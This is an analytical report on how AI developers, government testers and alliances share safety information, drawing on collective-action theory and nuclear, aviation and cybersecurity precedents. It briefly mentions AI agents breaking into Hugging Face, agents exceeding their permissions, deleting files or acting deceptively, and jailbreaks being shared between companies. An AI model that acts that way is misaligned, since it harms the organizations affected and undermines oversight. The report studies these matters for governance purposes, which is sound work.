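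The bottom row of the table matters most, because confidentiality terms may stop information from travelling along these paths. On the map, a warning from xAI could reach Amazon in four steps, through CAISI, Anthropic and the Forum. But CAISI may have promised xAI not to tell Anthropic, and Anthropic may have promised CAISI not to tell the Forum. If only the Forum passes information on, its members can still reach each other, but xAI is cut off from every other company. CAISI would still receive information from five developers but would not pass any of it on.

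The figures describe only formal ties. Betweenness is a fair measure of the Forum's centrality, because the Forum exists to pass information between companies. Degree is more useful for judging a government tester, because it shows how many developers the tester can examine.

The map also doesn't show how much is shared through each tie, or how often. A company that sends CAISI every new model with its safeguards removed has one tie on the map, the same as a company that has signed an agreement and sent nothing. The map omits ownership too, such as Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

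### Do well-connected companies share more?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored the 16 companies that had accepted the 2023 commitments by the end of 2024: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. They then searched documents the companies had published, with help from Perplexity, an AI search tool. A company got a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Four indicators concern information sharing: the three already mentioned (sharing with companies, sharing with governments and joining a forum) and whether that forum shares information on risks.

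OpenAI scored highest overall, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83%). Apple scored lowest, with four (13%), and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, each with at least 60%.

Some of this advantage comes from the scoring, because Forum membership helps a company on the two indicators about forums. But those two indicators are together worth less than seven percentage points, so they can't explain most of the difference. Forum members are also large companies that build frontier models, and they have staff whose job is to write about safety. According to the study, some of the commitments suited other signatories poorly because those companies mostly don't develop models.

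Relying on public documents makes information sharing particularly hard to measure. A company that privately warns a competitor about a jailbreak but publishes nothing would get the same score as one that warns nobody. A company may also lack the authority to reveal what it has told a government. The researchers discuss these limits and point out that only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

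The scores for protecting model weights have the same weakness. The average was 17%, and 11 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, got zero. Some of them may have poor security, but even a company with excellent security has a reason not to describe it in detail.

The study's evidence is also old, since it includes only documents collected by 31 December 2024, about three months before the Forum's members announced their agreement to share information. xAI has no score because it was not a signatory. The study is a poor guide to who was warning whom in 2026, though it is a good one to which companies documented their promises.

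*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, assessed the documents in which 12 companies explain how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low, but the standard is demanding for such a young industry, and the study scores written commitments rather than what companies do. It also found that a company would score 54% if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion. Better private channels would do little to close this gap, because the companies can already read each other's frameworks and have chosen not to copy them.

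Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let them lower their standards together. A company with such a policy needs accurate information about its rivals' safeguards, because it may relax its own if it wrongly believes that a rival has done so.

### A separate group around open models

Many companies outside the Forum have a newer group of their own, the Open Secure AI Alliance. The chipmaker Nvidia announced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral joined, and the Emirati company G42 had joined by the end of the month (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

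The Nvidia-led Open Secure AI alliance began with about 40 members and had more than 120 when Amazon joined in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Becomes The Newest Member Of Nvidia-Led Open Secure AI*. Microsoft was already a member. But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) noted that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were still not members in October.

Amazon's betweenness was zero in the nine-participant example, but adding the alliance makes Amazon and Microsoft the only companies with ties to both groups. Any path from Mistral to OpenAI would run through one of them. This doesn't mean that either company is free to pass on what it hears.

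Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released open models, so doing so does not separate the groups. According to Tech.eu, Google and OpenAI also signed the open letter that led to the alliance, but did not then join it.

With the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, the alliance has proposed a system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. It would work roughly like this:

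1. Organizations confidentially report security incidents and near misses involving AI agents.
2. The exchange analyzes the reports and notifies organizations that may be affected.
3. It looks for controls that have failed repeatedly.
4. It publishes recommendations based on what it has found.

This would fill a gap in the Forum's agreement, which has no separate category for incidents. It could also reach people who see different problems. Visa and Uber are members of the alliance, and a company that uses AI agents may notice one exceeding its permissions long before the developer does. Unlike the Forum's exchange, SAFE would also make some information public.

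It is less clear that members will use the hub. Tech.eu reported that Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was challenged on whether companies would share information with rivals. He acknowledged that some would ask whether sharing was best for them, and pointed to how many companies had joined. But a long membership list shows only that the hub has many connections. A company can join, contribute a free software tool, and never report an incident. A large membership might even discourage reports, since a company embarrassed by a near miss would have to trust more people to keep it quiet.

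The Linux Foundation runs the alliance and vets applicants. Weatherford said that hundreds of companies were waiting for approval and that some organizations might not be suitable. Vetting makes sense for a group that handles reports of security failures, but it means a small developer can remain outside the alliance as well as the Forum.

Companies outside these groups can still have safety policies. Cohere and G42 are not in the Forum, though both had published frameworks that SaferAI could score. But they have fewer ways to learn about a problem before it becomes public.

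### Chinese developers

No Chinese developer appears on the Forum's membership list or in CAISI's announced agreements, so this map shows no ties for any of them. They may well share safety information with one another and with Chinese authorities, but lists published by American organizations would not show it.

CAISI can test open Chinese models without a formal tie to their developers, as it did with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, but a developer learns what CAISI found only if CAISI tells it or publishes the results.

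The US–China incident channel announced in September 2026 could indirectly connect Chinese and American developers. If Z.ai discovered a dangerous flaw that also affected American models, it could tell the Chinese government, which could tell the US government, which could tell OpenAI. At each step, someone would have to decide that the warning was worth giving to a rival.

### Independent evaluators

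Commercial evaluators could be much more central than a list of memberships suggests. Irregular, for instance, sells its services to both developers and governments. If one evaluator worked for both Meta and xAI, it would shorten the path between them from four steps to two. But developers would stop hiring an evaluator that repeated their secrets to competitors.

Evaluators can probably still spread what they learn, though less directly. A tester who finds a new kind of attack on one client's model can try something similar on the next client's without explaining where the idea came from. This gives the second client a better test without revealing the first client's secret. Nobody outside could detect this sharing, so no map would include it.

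Academic evaluators usually have weaker ties to developers. Researchers in the African language community Masakhane built Uhura, a test of AI models in six African languages, and ran it on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They used free credits from OpenAI and could see only the models' inputs and outputs, and the providers could withdraw their access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined how much control evaluators had in Uhura and 11 other African evaluation projects.

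The researchers distinguish between authority over design and authority over infrastructure. People with design authority decide what to test, how to score it and what the results mean. People with infrastructure authority control the computers, data, funding and access to models. Adan and colleagues began with more than 200 sources and selected 12 projects from November 2022 to December 2025:

- In four, outside institutions controlled the infrastructure and most or all of the design.
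- In five, African researchers led the design but did not control any infrastructure for running tests.
- In three, they led the design and controlled at least part of the infrastructure.

Only two projects achieved what the study calls high independence, and neither was expensive. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 hours of high-end processor time to study speech recognition. A team at South African universities tested how well models classify the sentiment of tweets, using its own computers and some paid cloud services. Researchers who controlled only the design of their projects had partial independence at most.

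Adan and colleagues admit that this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. They also treat a charity's grant as money the evaluator controls, but a technology company's credits as only partly under the evaluator's control. This distinction is reasonable because a company can withdraw credits from a critic of its products, but a project also stops when its grant runs out.

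None of the projects documented access to the most sensitive safety information, such as an unreleased model or the inner workings of a company's private model. The most independent researchers were testing speech and sentiment, which didn't require a developer's confidential information.

### Who runs the joint tests?

Adan and colleagues then looked at three joint tests by the international network of government institutes to see whether richer participants had more control. They coded each of the ten institutes' roles in each test, which gave 29 records because the United States missed the third test. Seven records have no documented role because the report on the first test names only its leaders. Institutes that led a test also ran models in it. In the table, "contributed" means the reports mention other work, such as translation or analysis, but no model runs.

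| Institutes | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom | Led | Led | Led |
| United States | Led | Contributed | Did not take part |
| Japan | Not documented | Led | Contributed |
| Australia | Not documented | Ran models | Ran models |
| France, South Korea and the EU AI Office | Not documented | Contributed | Ran models |
| Canada and Kenya | Not documented | Contributed | Contributed |

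The American institute is a hub for developers, but it had only a small part in the joint tests after the first. Singapore has no frontier developer, yet it helped lead all three. For the February 2025 test, it ran two models in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide. A country can therefore become central to joint testing by building good tools, although this doesn't give it access to models before release. The models the study names (Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and Gemma 2) were already public when the institutes tested them.

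Kenya's role grew between tests. In February 2025 its staff labelled the models' answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis for that language. In July, when the institutes tested AI agents, Kenya also built ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. Kenya and France were the only participants to contribute new tasks without leading part of the test. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework. Of the four institutes that contributed substantially to the July test's design without leading it, only Kenya is not recorded as running a model.

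Canada had a similar role, so money is not the whole explanation. Canada translated material, labelled answers and analyzed results in Cantonese and Farsi, but has no documented model runs. The reports don't show whether either country wanted to do more. Both might have agreed to specialize, and the reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Adan and colleagues worry that the institutes best placed to notice mistakes had the least control over the tools. In the July test, AI models scored the answers and humans checked the scores. The humans disagreed with the models in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model, and usually most often for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute could recognize bad scoring in Kiswahili but could not change the scoring system. No Indian institute took part.

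The February test complicates this argument because automated scoring was least accurate for Japanese, where it disagreed with human reviewers 18.9% of the time, even though Japan helped lead the test and ran models itself. More control over a test evidently doesn't guarantee accurate scoring in a country's own language. The study doesn't claim that unequal control caused the errors.

To make participants more independent, Adan and colleagues propose that each get direct access to the models, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish its own results. They argue that giving Kenya more resources on the same terms would not close the gap. This argument is convincing for unreleased models, because a developer or a lead institute can refuse access however many computers Kenya has. It is less convincing for open models, which anyone may download and test. Kenya's institute already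 has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, lacks dedicated computing power.

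## Does a small group share safety information better than a large one?

A small group is better at handling dangerous details, because its members can keep track of one another and fewer people can leak what they know, but it is worse at warning others with the same problem. When a fix doesn't reveal how to exploit the flaw, it works best for a few organizations to share the details among themselves and then send the fix to everyone. Other industries offer some support for this approach, but the American nuclear industry's exchange, an obvious model for AI, includes every company that runs a plant.

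### Why small groups find it easier to cooperate

The best-known theory is in the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He studied "collective goods", which are benefits that a group can't withhold from any of its members. The AI industry's reputation for safety is one, so developers have an incentive to benefit from it without contributing to it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", because it implies that self-interested people contribute nothing unless their group is quite small or something makes them act.

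A member will provide a collective good alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost, that is, if F × V > C, where V is the good's value to the group, F is the fraction of that value the member receives, and C is the cost of the good.

Suppose reporting a flaw costs a developer $1 million in staff time and delays, but prevents a scandal that would cost the industry $12 million. If six developers would share that loss equally, reporting saves each of them $2 million, so any of them would report the flaw even if nobody else helped. With 60 developers, each saves only $200,000, so none has enough reason to report.

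A small group can sometimes cooperate even when no member would act alone, because members notice when one of them stops contributing and can stop too. In a large group nobody notices when a member stops, so Olson expected people to contribute only if they were compelled to or got something that non-contributors didn't. Gekker and colleagues suggest incentives of this kind for AI, such as giving companies access to others' incident reports only if they report their own.

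If one of the six members of the Frontier Model Forum sent nothing for a year, the other five could see that, but they couldn't see what it had to send. A company that found no jailbreaks would look the same as one that hid them. Pressure from other members should therefore work better against general laziness than against a decision to conceal one embarrassing flaw.

Olson also expected small groups to provide too little. Each member stops contributing when the burden exceeds its own gain, even if the others would still benefit. The member with the most at stake makes most of the contributions, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. In an AI exchange, the developer with the most users might supply most of the warnings.

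A small group also makes trust easier, because six companies can get to know the people who will read their reports. The Frontier Model Forum argues that sharing information loses its value quickly if companies fear that it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum also says its narrow scope connects the teams who build fixes and spares them large amounts of low-value information. Six companies can agree on rules sooner than 60, which matters because a flaw found today may be irrelevant within months.

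### Why a larger group can do better

In *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, Oliver and Marwell (1988) showed that Olson's conclusion depends on how the money or effort needed to provide a good changes as the group grows. If it stays the same, a larger group is more likely to include someone willing to provide the good. When the power fails, for example, someone nearly always calls the power company, even though each household could leave the call to a neighbor.

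The $12 million example favors small groups because it holds the total benefit fixed. If a scandal would cost each developer $2 million no matter how many there were, a company in a group of 60 would still gain by spending $1 million to prevent it.

Writing a warning takes about the same effort whether six companies read it or 60. But each extra reader might leak the details or use them to embarrass the sender, so sharing is riskier in a larger group. How much riskier depends largely on how sensitive the information is. A company might safely tell thousands of organizations that its agents sometimes delete files, but sending a working jailbreak to more than a few would be risky.

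Larger groups are also more likely to find a problem. Oliver and Marwell imagine that each user of a computer center has a 1% chance of being willing and able to pay for a network connection that everyone there can use. A center with 10 users has about a 10% chance of getting connected, while one with 100 users has about a 60% chance. The same reasoning applies to companies that might each discover a flaw and report it.

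A small group of similar companies may all miss the same problems, just as government institutes might if they all used the same tests. Companies outside the group also get no warning about flaws its members find. xAI, for instance, could have the same flaw as Meta and learn of it only when attackers exploited it.

Members may also protect one another. If each company knows about the others' near misses, none has much reason to tell a regulator first. Members can see what the others do, which discourages free-riding but also makes it easier to identify and punish a member that speaks to outsiders.

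Olson also distinguishes between groups that want to stay small and groups that want to grow. Companies selling the same product want fewer competitors because they share a pool of customers. The same companies may want more allies when they lobby for a tax cut that benefits them all. AI developers are in both positions, since a new member can bring useful warnings about attacks but may also compete for their customers. That competition gives existing members a reason to make entry requirements stricter than necessary for safety, which is one reason to be careful about giving such a group an antitrust exemption.

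### How many organizations should know?

Suppose that 60 organizations have the same flaw, and that each one told how to exploit it has a 2% chance of leaking the details before anybody has a fix. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak when n organizations are told is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 11% for six organizations and 70% for all 60.

To compare the harm, suppose also that:

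- if the details leak, attackers hit half of the 60 organizations;
- if they don't leak, every organization in the group gets a fix in time;
- attackers eventually discover the flaw themselves and hit half of the organizations that still lack the fix.

| Who is told | Chance of a leak | Organizations protected if nothing leaks | Expected number attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six get the details and the fix | 11% | 6 | 27 |
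| All 60 get the details and the fix | 70% | 60 | 21 |
| Six get the details, then all 60 get the fix | 11% | 60 | 3 |

In the top row, a leak leads to 30 attacks. Without one, attackers eventually hit 27 of the 54 organizations that nobody warned. The expected number of attacks is therefore 0.11 × 30 + 0.89 × 27, or about 27. The small group is far less likely to leak than the large one but still does slightly worse, because it leaves most organizations unwarned.

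Whether telling fewer organizations leads to fewer attacks depends on how likely attackers are to find the flaw without help. If the chance is below about 74%, telling only six organizations leads to fewer attacks than telling all 60. Restricting the information therefore makes more sense for an obscure flaw than for one that any persistent user would find.

Tiered sharing, in the bottom row, does much better than either alternative because it separates the dangerous details from the fix. But attackers may be able to work out the flaw from the fix. Tiered sharing still beats telling only six organizations if attackers are less likely to do this than to find the flaw on their own. It beats telling all 60 if the chance of them working it out from the fix is below about 74%.

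This should work well when a developer can repair its own model and customers only have to switch to the new version. It would work less well for a jailbreak that affects several companies' models, because each company may need examples of the attack to train its own model to refuse it. A middle option is to send the examples only to developers whose models have the flaw, whether or not they belong to the group.

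Better security would also reduce the risk of a leak. If each organization had a 0.2% chance of leaking, a group of 60 would have the same 11% chance of a leak as the group of six. But leaks may not be independent, since one intruder could break into a cloud service that several members use. The body running the exchange also holds a copy. If it is as likely to leak as a member, the small group's chance of a leak rises from 11% to 13%.

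### Nuclear power

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Every US utility with a nuclear plant is a member (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). INPO collects data from the plants, sends reviewers to inspect them, and passes the lessons to its members. It also exchanges operating data with plants abroad through a world association of operators.

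INPO's reviews are private, so members can admit problems without publicity. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's success to these highly critical reviews and to the involvement of top executives from every plant. Members also face outside pressure from insurers, who consult INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price, and from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can legally enforce its own rules. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive" than his agency's.

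Reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident and more than 90% of the time by the late 2000s. Modelling at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 found that INPO's work had reduced unexpected shutdowns. INPO executive Jeff Place estimates that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so members had a financial reason to cooperate.

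It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every US nuclear utility belongs to it and there are no American non-members to compare them with. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the industry's trade association, credits the utilities' safety culture, a strong regulator and risk-based rules as well as INPO. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place himself gives the utilities most of the credit.

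INPO is also better evidence for including everyone than for keeping a group small. According to an older description on the NRC's website, INPO had 27 members, and the industry gave it authority to pressure any of them because one utility's actions affect all the others. The Forum has fewer members and leaves out xAI and every Chinese developer, whose accidents could also hurt its members' reputations.

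The comparison with AI has other weaknesses. In 1979 most American utilities served their own regions and had little reason to hide good ideas from one another, while AI developers compete for the same customers. INPO's reviewers also visit plants, whereas the Forum's exchange relies on what its members choose to send. And inspectors have a better idea of what to look for in a reactor than in an AI system. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of catastrophic risk are less clear for AI.

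INPO is now having trouble getting new reactor companies to join. Of nine companies in a federal program for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers by April 2026. INPO had signed confidentiality agreements with seven more reactor companies and was in early talks with another five. A consultant who used to work at the NRC told Camacho that newcomers haven't seen the benefits of membership and may regard it as more red tape. Devanney, a critic, blames INPO. He says that the big utilities control it, so it isn't inclined to welcome new competition, and that a plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium.

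Both explanations are plausible and could apply to AI. An exchange designed by the largest developers may cost too much for a start-up or require information that the start-up doesn't collect. An AI exchange could charge small companies less and send them urgent warnings before they qualify for full membership.

A successful private exchange can also become a reason for less public oversight. Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans to reduce the NRC's plant inspections. INPO wrote the section on the industry's safety work in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, the American submission to an international review.

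Sharing some results with the regulator could make such an exchange more useful to the public. Members of Congress raised this possibility when they requested the review that became GAO (1991), by Congress's audit office. They noted that evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could supplement the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own work.

### Aviation

Aviation separates safety reporting from punishment. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other workers can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. People who report unintentional violations can often avoid a penalty from the regulator.

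NASA can't verify every report, but several people may describe the same event. A captain who blames a controller knows that the controller and the first officer can report the event too. This safeguard differs from INPO's inspections and works better when many people take part.

Flying has become much safer since NASA's confidential reporting system began in the 1970s, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. The number of reports is a poor measure of success, since it can rise when flying gets more dangerous or when people trust the system more. There is stronger evidence that confidential reporting can reach a whole industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, cites NASA's system and a data exchange called STEADES as industry-wide programs that make reporting easy while preserving privacy.

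By contrast, the paper describes AI incident data as deep but narrow. Each company has detailed logs of its own failures, while public databases cover more companies but rely on public information. The paper suggests that insurers could combine the two, though it notes that insurers have usually kept private the data that might help them set better prices than their competitors.

The paper also calls anonymizing AI incidents "an eminently solvable engineering problem". This may be true for businesses that use AI agents, because an incident report could come from any of thousands of them, just as a report about a near miss on an airliner could come from any of thousands of crews. It is doubtful for frontier developers, because there are so few of them.

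AI reporting also usually depends on a company deciding to disclose something. An aviation-style system would let individual engineers report near misses to a neutral body, even if their employers preferred to say nothing. The engineers would need protection from retaliation and clear rules about trade secrets. Companies could help by deciding in advance which types of events are reportable, as one researcher recommends in work reviewed by *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). That would make it harder to dismiss those events as trivial when they happen.

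Even a good reporting system works mainly after something has gone wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that incident reporting limits further harm and reveals weak controls, but doesn't prevent the original hazard. The aviation industry can learn from many small mistakes before a major accident, but AI developers may not always get as many warnings.

### Cybersecurity

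In cybersecurity, companies in the same sector share warnings through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs). A bank that detects a new attack can tell its sector's center, which passes the warning to other banks. Government agencies can also send and receive information through these centers.

Gekker and colleagues propose a similar center for AI, where developers and major users would share incidents, near misses, flaws and lessons. They list ways to keep members contributing, including fees and contribution requirements. They would also restrict who can see sensitive information and how members can use it, and legally protect companies that report in good faith. These measures could make a large group more trustworthy, but a company that pays its fees could still hide its worst failure.

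The paper describes such centers as "proven effective" in finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors, but doesn't say how many attacks they have prevented. That number would be hard to measure, because a company that blocks an attack after a warning may never know whether the attack would have succeeded without the warning. Still, the centers are a useful precedent because they show that competitors can run a shared exchange for years.

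The comparison with banks works best for attacks on AI companies, where the reporting company is the victim, as a bank usually is. It is weaker for dangerous behavior by a model, which the company itself may have caused.

Cyber defenders also have established formats for describing an attack. AI companies agree less on what counts as an incident, or how to describe one so that another company can check its own models. Defenders can put a list of suspicious network addresses straight into a filter, but a report that an AI agent "acted deceptively" is of little use without the task, the agent's tools and the test conditions. Gekker and colleagues therefore want to extend the existing cybersecurity formats to AI.

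### What the July 2026 survey measured

The survey by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing second for importance, but it involved a small group of specialists and didn't cover the size of an exchange. Interviews with five of the 30 experts invited helped produce an initial list of 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) suggested more and scored the projects for importance. Seven other experts later estimated how much effort each project would take.

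Participants scored importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 respectively, then averaged them. They calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing average importance by the product of average effort and one more than the number of existing efforts.

The entry on information and incident sharing combines three projects that participants had scored separately:

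| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Governments share intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| A better system for sharing across industry and government, such as an ISAC | 37.89 | 0.08 |
| Recommended protocols for sharing AI security incidents | 32.50 | 0.59 |

The first of these projects, in which governments would pass intelligence to companies, ranked second for importance. The protocols ranked sixth for cost-effectiveness. An exchange like an ISAC ranked seventh for importance and would not have made the cost-effectiveness list by itself.

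Small differences between these scores mean little. If all 14 participants scored a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by more than six points. The top-ranked project scored only 0.14 higher than government intelligence sharing. The researchers also recruited participants through professional networks, so people outside them may have different priorities.

The cost-effectiveness scores have another problem, because the researchers counted existing efforts mainly from public sources and could have missed confidential ones. If they found one effort and missed another, the project's score would be 50% too high. They are especially likely to miss information-sharing efforts, since companies and governments have good reasons to keep their exchanges private.

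## What do participants gain, and what do those left out lose?

Companies close to the US government's review process learned about its rules early and had a chance to influence them. They may also get useful test results and a better reputation, but there is less evidence for these gains. Developers who are left out lose information and time to prepare. Makers of open-weight models avoid the review but can't tell customers that they passed it.

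### Who attended the August briefing?

*白宫召集AI巨头闭门会* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director explained the voluntary testing framework to more than ten American companies on 4 August 2026. Microsoft attended along with the better-known AI developers, and Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that "a variety of smaller companies" did too. But a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Both accounts could be right, because Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) refers to several staff-level meetings that day.

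None of these reports gives a full list of those invited, so it is unclear which smaller companies were included. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan they feared such frameworks could entrench closed models that customers saw as "government-approved".

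### Early knowledge of the rules

Companies at the briefing learned that officials preferred to review nearly finished models, so they could plan their releases to leave time for a review just before launch. Companies that officials had not briefed would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms, a difficulty raised in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

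Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had an even earlier start because they had given feedback on a draft, Axios reported. But Semafor wrote on the day of the meeting that these three companies and Meta had not seen the details. Officials may have shown them only parts of the text, or an earlier version.

There is therefore good evidence that participants learn things early, but the commercial value of that knowledge is still an inference. Many developers left out had less advanced models that the framework probably wouldn't cover anyway. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that even Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not have to submit their models. An uninvited developer has the most to lose if its closed model is close to the secret threshold, because the model may need a review without the developer knowing.

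### Influence over how officials define risk

CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies* reports that major AI companies worked closely with the White House on both the June executive order and the framework. Industry representatives had argued that a 90-day review would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and the signed order allowed only 30 days.

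The companies didn't all want the same thing. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supported the voluntary reviews in the May draft. President Trump cancelled the signing about three hours before the ceremony. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the AI adviser David Sacks had all spoken to him since the previous evening. A source also said that Trump "just hates regulation", so he may have needed little persuading.

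Meta and Musk's xAI had fewer formal ties to the Forum and the testing centre than Anthropic and OpenAI did, but may have had more influence over Trump's decision. Sharing more safety information with officials apparently doesn't guarantee more political influence.

Companies may gain a more formal role in safety reviews. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an independent agency that would give them a significant say, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting*. In December, six companies that had signed a separate accord with the White House agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. If customers come to expect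 these controls from every developer, smaller companies may have to meet standards that their largest competitors wrote.

### Test results and reputation

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), companies that submit a model may work more closely with government agencies on security, but they may also face more probing questions about the model's architecture, training data and red-teaming results. A developer thus gives up some secrets in the hope of learning about flaws it missed.

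Forlini reports that the US government worked with Anthropic on security before two of its models returned to the market in June, and with OpenAI before the July release of GPT-5.6. She doesn't name any flaw that government testers found but the companies had missed. British testers' work on GPT-5 led to specific fixes, which is stronger evidence that a developer can benefit from state testing. A developer outside these arrangements could pay a commercial evaluator, but that evaluator might lack the classified knowledge available to government testers.

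There is even less evidence for a gain in reputation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in September that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A company could therefore publicize only the reviews that went well.

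Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, particularly if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. A source told Axios that companies cooperate to stay in the government's "good graces". These accounts help explain why developers submit models, but they don't show that customers prefer models that officials have reviewed.

### Does the exclusion of open-weight models help their developers?

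The framework excludes open-weight models "at least for now", according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The most obvious benefit to their developers is speed, because they can release models without waiting for a review. CNN reports that experts think open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If an open model were three months behind and a review delayed its closed competitor by 30 days, the gap would shrink to about two months. The benefit would be smaller if the closed developer could use those 30 days to prepare for launch.

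Open-weight developers could also lose customers because of their exclusion. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two similar models. The maker of the closed model says the NSA has examined it, while the maker of the open one can't cite a review. The hospital might choose the closed model even if the NSA had found serious problems with it, because the results are secret. Companies working with open weights told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could volunteer their models for review.

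Some evidence goes against this fear. Pierre Stock of the French developer Mistral told CNN that companies in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models because they can build their own cyber defences with them. Mistral makes such models, so he has an interest in saying this. In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 76% of respondents expected their organizations to use more open-source AI over the next several years. But they answered before the framework existed, so the survey can't show how customers reacted to it.

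The exclusion therefore probably helps open-weight developers at first, but it could hurt them later if federal agencies, insurers or large customers began to require a government review. Officials could reduce this risk by letting open-weight developers volunteer for testing before release.

The exclusion also gives American developers no advantage over Chinese companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that it could give Chinese open-source companies a "boost". The exclusion was also a setback for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

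Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who supports open models, met Trump and the Commerce secretary the week before the briefing. This doesn't prove that he changed the policy. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also wanted to support American open-source AI, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

### What is early access worth to a trusted partner?

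Trusted partners gain time to fix their systems. Suppose a power company needs 40 days to find and repair the flaws a new model can reveal. If it gets the model on release day, attackers have up to 40 days to exploit those flaws. Getting the model 30 days early would cut this to 10 days. Early access is most valuable for flaws in the company's own custom software, because the maker of a commercial product can send a fix to every customer, whether or not they are trusted partners.

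A security firm also gains commercially because it can learn to use the model and offer clients better protection before its competitors. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, warn that officials who help choose partners gain "a lever to pick winners and losers", and that organizations left out may be less prepared for new threats. They still think these drawbacks are worth accepting because the cyber threats are serious.

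Before the government became involved, developers chose their own partners. Anthropic offered its Mythos model through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme, Daybreak. The partners often included major customers, according to a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), so selection by companies isn't necessarily fairer than selection by the government.

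Two people told CNBC in July that the administration had begun deciding who got access. One source said Gold Eagle, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving companies. A White House official denied that the White House approved releases and said decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The executive order calls for a joint choice. In September, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to give more American and foreign partners access to Mythos 5.1, according to Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. This suggests that officials had some say in who got access, but it doesn't show that they made the final decision.

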